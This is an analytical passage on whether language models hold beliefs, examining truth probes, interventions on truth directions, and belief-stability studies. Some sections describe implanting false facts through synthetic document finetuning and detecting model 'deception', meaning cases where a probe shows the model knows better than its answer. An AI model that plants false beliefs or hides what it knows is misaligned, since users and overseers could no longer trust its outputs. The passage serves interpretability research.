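Even a perfectly rational believer could change its mind repeatedly. Suppose the odds that the model is conscious start at 2 to 1, each speech against divides them by 4, and each speech in favour multiplies them by 4. The odds then go from 2:1 to 1:2 and back with each pair of opposing speeches. This pattern requires every speech to contain new arguments of the same strength. Repeating an old argument adds no evidence, so it should not change the odds. If the readings still changed, something other than evidence would be causing the change.

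The question may also mean different things on the two sides. "You" could refer to whichever character is speaking. On one side, "conscious" may describe a system that monitors its own states, and on the other, a system that has felt experiences. Lewis guarded against this problem by specifying that "roughly" meant within 20 degrees, since with a looser standard his three beliefs about Princeton could all have been true.

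Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish pretence from belief by what makes each go wrong. If someone who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant believes they are, the belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas imagining the same thing is not. They argue that a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs, because its internal states can be judged only by how well they help with prediction. Training that rewards truthful answers can make truth a further standard for those states.

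By the same reasoning, training that rewards staying in character could give some states a different standard, faithfulness to the character. If the state behind the probe's changing readings is one of these, it is working correctly when it changes with the context, and pretence describes it better than belief does. But the same network goes through both kinds of training, so knowing how developers trained it doesn't tell us which standard applies to a particular state.

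### Could anything count against a context-bound belief?

If beliefs can be active in some contexts and not in others, a defender can explain any failed probe by saying that the belief was inactive, so it may seem that no result could count against the belief. Egan warns that with enough fragments, each guiding a small enough piece of behaviour, we could "explain" anything a person did, but only by restating their actions.

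The usual reply is that a fragment must still predict behaviour within its own context. Suppose researchers ask a model ten yes-or-no questions that bear on its consciousness while it argues for one side, and ten more while it argues for the other. The answers can form 2²⁰ patterns, or about a million. If every question has its own fragment, all of these patterns fit the theory. If there is instead one fragment for each side, and whether it represents the model as conscious settles all ten answers, only four patterns fit, so the theory could easily turn out to be wrong.

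This works only if researchers decide what counts as a context before they see the answers. Egan mentions two further ways to limit the number of fragments. Researchers could require fragments to match something in the mind's actual structure, or to follow from general principles for interpreting behaviour. The first requirement is more practical for language models than for people, because researchers can look for a state that is active in the right context and check whether altering it changes the model's answers there.

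Some existing results already show that the idea can fail. Gemma's answers after the chakras conversation fit a fairly simple description, since they were wrong on every chakra question and mostly right on general facts. But Schouten and colleagues changed the readings with random characters. To treat those readings as beliefs, we might need a new fragment for each string, and it would then be better to say that they weren't readings of a belief.

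A fragment that predicts behaviour within a context may still not be a belief, though, because a good actor also answers consistently in character. A belief should also respond to evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that a state is a belief only if the believer can revise it in response to strong evidence against it. Egan allows that evidence may change some fragments and not others, but a state that no evidence could change would look more like an actor's role. If a decisive objection changed the probe's readings of the debating model while the model's role stayed the same, that would favour belief over pretence.

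## Tests that separate absent belief, a poor probe and a context-bound state

If a probe works on plain statements but fails in a new context, the model may have no state that tracks whether claims are true, the probe may miss a state that exists, or the state may guide the model only in some contexts. The failure alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Five further tests can narrow the possibilities, but each may fail to distinguish between at least two of them.

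### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Absent belief | Poor probe | Context-bound state | Pairs it can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint fitting, scored on a context left out of training | Low whichever context is left out | High in the context where the first probe failed | High in other left-out contexts, low or inverted in that one | Absent belief and context-bound state, if only the failed context is left out |
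| Frozen probe, with generic facts as a control | No reliable ranking of generic facts or disputed claims | Fails on generic facts too | Ranks generic facts correctly, fails on disputed claims | Poor probe and context-bound state, if the context changes every verdict |
| Intervention on the direction | Little effect on answers in any context | A better-fitted direction changes answers in both contexts | Changes answers where the state is active; elsewhere has no effect, or a normal one if a different verdict has taken its place | Absent belief and poor probe, if researchers try only the failed direction; poor probe and context-bound state, if a direction works in both contexts |
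| Agreement with behaviour inside each context | Answers and choices follow no consistent verdict | The model acts on the right verdict while the probe reads the wrong one | Readings, answers and choices change together | Poor probe and context-bound state, if the probe reads the coming answer |
| Transfer by a nonlinear or multi-layer probe | Usually fails | Succeeds if the layer or the linear form was at fault | Fails in the new context | Absent belief and context-bound state, if it fails; absent belief and poor probe, if it succeeds |

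Generic facts are claims unrelated to the new context, such as "Copper conducts electricity" in a conversation about chakras. They work as a control because a general change in how the model encodes truth would disrupt the probe's readings on them too. The probe has to stay frozen, since refitting it could hide such a change. Lampinen and colleagues used this control and found that their probe still ranked general facts correctly after the chakras conversation. Researchers also need to test the disputed claims outside the conversation, because the probe may never have worked on that subject. The control fails when a context also reverses the readings on generic facts, as the opposite-day prompt did, because researchers then can't tell whether the model changed how it encodes truth or which claims it treats as true.

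A nonlinear probe could succeed even when the model has no belief, because the probe can do the reasoning itself. Suppose the activations record separately whether Paris is in France (1 or −1) and whether the sentence is affirmative (1) or negated (−1), but the model doesn't combine the two. A linear probe can't combine them either, but a nonlinear one can multiply them and get every answer right. Success with a more flexible probe therefore shows less about what the model has worked out.

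### An invented failure

Suppose a probe trained on plain statements has an AUROC of 0.96 on 100 medical claims, half of them true. After a long conversation in which the model promotes a herbal remedy, the probe's AUROC on the same claims is 0.25. These numbers, and those in the table, are invented.

| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Joint fitting on several other contexts | AUROC of 0.31 in the remedy conversation and 0.91 in debates, each left out of training in turn |
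| Frozen probe on generic facts in the remedy conversation | AUROC of 0.94 |
| Pushing activations towards "true" along the joint direction | Share of claims the model endorses rises from 51% to 86% without the conversation, and from 52% to 84% after it |
| Agreement with behaviour | The model judges 93 claims correctly without the conversation and 28 after it; afterwards, the probe's readings match 87 of its judgements and 81 of its choices of treatment |
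| Multi-layer nonlinear probe trained on plain statements | AUROC of 0.33 in the remedy conversation |

A context-bound state best explains these results. The 93 correct judgements count against the view that the model never tracked these claims. The results on generic facts and debates make a poor probe less likely, because the direction still works on other subjects in the same conversation and on other kinds of text. The intervention changes answers about equally in both settings, so the model still seems to use the direction. The medical claims have moved along it, and the model's judgements and choices have changed to match.

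A different result in one row could change the conclusion. If the model had still judged 93 claims correctly after the conversation, the reversed readings would point to a poor probe. If the multi-layer probe had scored 0.95, the original verdict would still have been readable somewhere in the model even though the model's answers followed a different verdict, which would look more like pretence.

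Even the results in the table don't show that the model believes what it says about the remedy, because it may have accepted the claims only for the length of the conversation.

### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A network can compute information that its later steps don't use. Suppose an activation has two numbers, both 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The next layer multiplies the first number by 3 to get a score for the answer TRUE, and it doesn't use the second. A probe with weights (0, 1) classifies every statement correctly from the second number, even though that number has no effect on the answer.

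If we add 2 to the second number of a false statement, (−1, −1), the probe's output changes to "true", but the preference for TRUE stays at −3. If we add 2 to the first number instead, the preference rises to 3, although the probe still classifies the statement as false. Both numbers track truth equally well, so we have to change them to find out which one the model uses.

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, warned that a probe's success or failure doesn't establish whether a model uses a feature. Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition therefore needs a separate test.

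*From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes two such tests for a model that answers "Yes" or "No" to short factual statements. Researchers can add the truth direction to the activations for a false statement and check whether the answer changes from "No" to "Yes". They can also remove the component along that direction from the activations for a true statement and check whether the answer changes from "Yes" to "No".

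Addition tests whether a change along the direction is enough to change the answer, while removal tests whether the model needs the direction. Addition can change the answer even when removal doesn't. If the next layer in the example added the two numbers together, a true statement, (1, 1), would give a preference of 2. Setting the second number to 0 would reduce this to 1, and the model would still answer TRUE because the first number carries the same information. So when removal leaves the answer unchanged, the model may still have used the direction.

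### Marks and Tegmark's interventions

Marks and Tegmark (2023) carried out the best-known early interventions on a truth direction. They had already swapped activations between statements about Chicago and Toronto, and found that activations at the end of the statement and at the end of the whole prompt both affect the answer. But converting the activations at the end of the prompt directly into words gave "true" or "TRUE", so changing them would have amounted to editing the answer. Marks and Tegmark therefore intervened at the end of the statement, which left the model to work out its answer from the altered activations.

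They measured the effect with D, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. The normalised indirect effect is

(D after the intervention − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

For example, if D averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and an intervention on false statements raises it to 0.42, the effect is 1.02/1.2 = 0.85. For true statements, the effect is how far D falls towards its average for false ones, divided by the same 1.2.

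In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction trained on both affirmative and negated statements about cities had an effect of 0.85 when added to false statements and 0.97 when subtracted from true ones. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for this kind of experiment, reproduced the result with effects of 0.88 and 0.98, so the finding doesn't depend on one research group's code.

These large effects are good evidence that the direction influences the answer. They don't show that the direction represents truth, since one that represented "the answer will be TRUE" could have the same effect. The prompt that Marks and Tegmark used to find these activations contained earlier statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, so the model could already have been computing a label by the end of the last statement.

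Asking "Is this statement false?" would help to distinguish a representation of truth from a direction for positive answers. Pushing the former towards "true" should make the model more likely to answer "No", while pushing the latter should make "Yes" more likely. Schouten and colleagues avoided the problem differently, by altering the activations of a premise and measuring the effect on a different claim.

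To test whether a state is context-bound, researchers also have to repeat the intervention in the new context. Marks and Tegmark worked with plain statements, so their results can't show whether the model uses the direction during a role-play. The choice of direction also matters, because a direction that classifies well can steer badly, as Ying and colleagues' general direction did.

### Relabelling the data and changing the prompt

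In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used both probes and prompts to try to measure how often models retract beliefs. Their framework, P-StaT, takes its idea of stability from Leitgeb's theory that a belief should survive new information compatible with it.

Dies and colleagues used true and false statements about cities, medical treatments and the meanings of words, plus two kinds of statement that are neither true nor false of the real world. Synthetic statements involve invented names that no model should have seen, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." Fictional statements come from well-known stories, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. They also generated noise, made of random numbers with roughly the same spread as real activations.

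In the probing experiments, researchers trained a linear probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they relabelled the synthetic statements as true, trained the probe again and tested both versions on the same held-out true statements. If the old probe classified a statement as true and the new one didn't, they counted this as a retraction. They repeated this with fictional statements and noise in place of the synthetic statements.

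In the prompting experiments, each model first answered whether a true statement was true, false or neither. It then answered the same question preceded by 100 synthetic or fictional statements. A retraction means that the model answered "true" the first time but not the second.

The table shows retractions as a percentage of all true statements tested. The probing figures come from the latest version of the study, which covered 21 models, and the prompting figures come from an earlier version, which covered 16 of them.

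| | Probing: synthetic | Probing: fictional | Probing: noise | Prompting: synthetic | Prompting: fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.7% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 36.3% | 26.1% |
| Medical treatments | 2.7% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Word meanings | 4.1% | 4.2% | 3.9% | 21.4% | 18.4% |

Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar statements unsettle a model's beliefs more than familiar fiction does. The prompting figures fit this conclusion, but the probing figures show the opposite for cities and are almost equal for the two kinds of statement about word meanings.

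A more basic objection to the probing experiments is that relabelling the data changes the probe but not the model or its activations. Suppose a true statement has the activation (1, −2), and the original probe has weights (1, 0) and a threshold of zero. The statement scores 1, which counts as true. If training on the new labels changes the weights to (1, 1), the score becomes −1 and the statement counts as retracted, even though its activation is still (1, −2).

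The noise results support the objection. Labeling random numbers as true in a probe's training data provides no evidence about where a city is. Yet it caused about as many retractions as the synthetic statements did for medical treatments and word meanings, and more for cities. With a difference-of-means probe, noise caused retractions for 32% to 73% of the true statements. Dies and colleagues attribute this to that probe's sensitivity, not to unstable representations. Probe sensitivity could also explain the smaller figures from their preferred probe.

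The results also changed a lot between versions of the study. In the earlier version, relabelling synthetic statements caused 3,233 retractions for word meanings, or 32.7% of the statements tested. The later version has only 522, although it includes all 16 of the original models and five more. The models' beliefs presumably hadn't become more stable, so most of the difference must come from the data or the analysis.

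The probing figures reflect how a model's activations are arranged. If synthetic statements lie close to true ones, a probe can include them without excluding many true statements. If they lie elsewhere, the probe's decision boundary may have to rotate. This could help explain how a model represents unfamiliar claims, but it can't distinguish a stable belief from an unstable one, because the test does nothing to the model that could change its beliefs.

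The objection doesn't apply to the prompting experiments, where the model receives different text. In the earlier version, the synthetic statements reversed about 59% of the models' initial "true" answers about cities. A list of made-up place names is no evidence against Surat being in India, so the models' answers do seem unstable.

Some of this effect may come from the multiple-choice format. With no added text, the models labeled only 61% of the true statements about cities as true, while the probes classified 94% of them as true, so the models answered wrongly about many statements that their activations marked as true. But Dies and colleagues found that the order of the conditions stayed largely the same when they used shorter lists, and when the comparison prompt contained true statements instead of no added text.

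A useful next step would be to apply the original probe, without retraining, to activations recorded after the 100 statements. If its readings stayed the same while the model's answers changed, the instability would probably lie in how the model produces answers. If both changed, it would be more likely that the model had changed its judgment of what is true. Testing the probe on generic facts could help rule out a change in how the model represents truth.

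### Implanting false facts

A capable model gets most ordinary test statements right, so they make it hard to tell what is true from what the model believes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Believe It or Not* by trying to make models believe false claims. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and 24 claims, which ranged from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

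They compared three ways of implanting a claim. The first was a persuasive system prompt. The second, AlphaEdit, alters the weights linked to particular facts. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Slocum and colleagues then tested how deeply the model held each claim:

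- **Generality.** Does the model use the claim in tasks that don't mention it? A model told that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** Does the claim survive a challenge? The researchers told the model that it had learned something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns.
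- **Internal representation.** Does a truth probe classify the claim as true and the fact it replaced as false?

For the last test, they trained a logistic regression probe on 200 generic questions with right and wrong answers, checked it on Marks and Tegmark's statements, and applied it to the implanted claims. They trained the probe on the altered model rather than reusing one trained before the change. But the probe learned that model's truth direction from the generic questions, so it still had to classify claims it hadn't been trained on.

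System prompts and synthetic documents both did well on generality and on the truth probe, except with the most absurd claims. Models trained on documents were more robust. They usually kept the claim when challenged, while models that had only received a system prompt often gave it up. AlphaEdit did poorly on generality and robustness. In a further experiment, giving the trained Qwen3-32B up to 1,200 tokens to think made almost no difference.

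So a probe with a generic-facts control can give similar readings for a claim that survives a challenge and one that doesn't. In the invented remedy example, the probe's readings alone therefore couldn't show whether the model had come to believe the claims or was going along with the conversation.

The challenge is also ambiguous, because one version is an instruction to answer according to what the model actually believes and not what it was taught. A model that was only following a system prompt might drop the claim because it received this new instruction. The debate is a better test in this respect because the other model gives reasons.

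Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they hadn't implanted. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. But among those implanted with synthetic documents, they missed all the ones about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

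This shows that the activations for most implanted falsehoods differ in some way from those for true claims, but not that the model disbelieves the falsehoods. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text is. The implanted true claims ruled out the possibility that the probe merely detects synthetic training, but they didn't rule out every such difference between the texts. A jointly fitted probe can therefore succeed on a left-out subject by using something other than whether the model treats a claim as true.

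One result looks a lot like a context-bound state. The model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but, with the same weights, identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. Applying a frozen probe during each task, with generic facts as a control, could show whether the model's internal representation of the law's truth also changed. That representation might instead have stayed the same while the request for criticism prompted the model to look for mistakes.

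### Why probes and answers disagree

Comparing a probe with behaviour seems simple, but a disagreement can arise in several ways. Liu, Casper and colleagues studied this in 2023 with two models that are now old, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They trained linear probes to classify answers as correct or incorrect, and compared them with the probabilities that the models gave to the same answers. These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

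| | BoolQ (general yes–no questions) | SciQ (science exam questions) | CREAK (factual claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of the two | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

When a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, the probe's confidence helps show whether the model knew better than it said. Liu and colleagues called such a disagreement "deception" only if the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, though they didn't mean that the model intended to deceive. If the model was confidently wrong but the probe was unsure, they called it confabulation. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and the probe gives the right one 0.55. The probe is scored as correct, but 0.55 is hardly evidence of hidden knowledge.

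Liu and colleagues also found what they called heterogeneity, where the probe did better on some questions and the model's answers did better on others. Most disagreements were heterogeneity or confabulation. Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors there. The model's accuracy on CREAK was no better than guessing, and they thought a better prompt would probably change the pattern.

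The comparison also favours the probe, because the probe was trained on many labelled examples and the model was given none. After GPT2-XL itself was trained on questions with correct answers, its answers became more accurate than the probe's on SciQ and CREAK, but not on BoolQ.

Averaging the probe's and model's probabilities improved on the probe alone in four of six cases. Liu and colleagues inferred that the model must encode some of the information nonlinearly, which would mean that a linear probe couldn't read it. The result doesn't show this, because the probe read the activation after the answer, while the model's answer depends on the activation just before it. The missing information could have been linearly readable at that earlier token.

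Researchers testing whether a probe agrees with a model's behaviour should look mainly at cases where both are confident, and try more than one prompt. Otherwise, they may mistake an uncertain probe or a badly worded question for a difference between what the model believes and what it says.

### The argument from behaviour

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that this kind of probing cannot establish belief without studying behaviour in many contexts. Researchers usually look for an internal state that meets a list of conditions, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's. But a state of acceptance, in which a model accepts a claim for some purpose, could meet the same conditions. It can guide the model's output, apply to many subjects and fit reasonably well with the model's other states.

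Friedman and Duede say that to tell belief from acceptance, we need to vary the evidence, which should change beliefs, and the practical stakes, which should change only what the model accepts. A probe trained to match labels on a fixed dataset can't show this difference. They make the same point about fragmented beliefs, since we have to observe the model in many situations to find out which belief guides it in each.

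We could apply this to Bratman's example of the person planning a house. A model could estimate building costs in four conditions:

| | Running out of money would be a disaster | Running out of money would hardly matter |
|---|---|---|
| No new information | A | B |
| New quotes from builders, all low | C | D |

If a state represents the model's belief about the likely cost, it should change between A and C, and between B and D, but not between A and B. If it changes between A and B, it looks more like acceptance. The model's planned budget should depend on the stakes either way, so researchers would also need to ask the model to bet on the final cost. This design could help distinguish a context-bound belief from a policy of assuming the worst.

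Friedman and Duede recommend severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Suppose the hypothesis is that a probe reads the state that guides a model's answers. If this is true, the probe's readings and the model's answers might agree on 90% of well-known facts (all figures here are invented). If the probe reads something else that correlates with truth, they might still agree on 85%, because both are mostly correct. Agreement on any one fact then favours the hypothesis by a factor of only 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. On claims where the readings have reversed, the rates might be 90% and 10%, so each agreement would favour the hypothesis by a factor of 9.

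The argument works well against inferring belief from a probe's accuracy on one dataset, but less well against probes in general, because researchers can apply a frozen probe in many contexts. Interventions also measure behaviour, since their result is a change in what the model says or does. Behavioural tests can also miss differences between models. In the study of implanted facts, models that had received only a system prompt used the false claim in practical tasks much as trained models did, and a direct challenge was needed to tell them apart. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can contribute, but think behaviour should come first.

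Behavioural tests also have to separate unstable beliefs from lack of ability. If a model changes a correct answer to a wrong one as a problem gets longer, it may have lost track of the problem. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, and testing whether the model stays consistent with its choice as the text continues. Larger size alone didn't make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics did. The same training increased the number of logical failures, so a model can become more consistent in its choices while reasoning worse about them.
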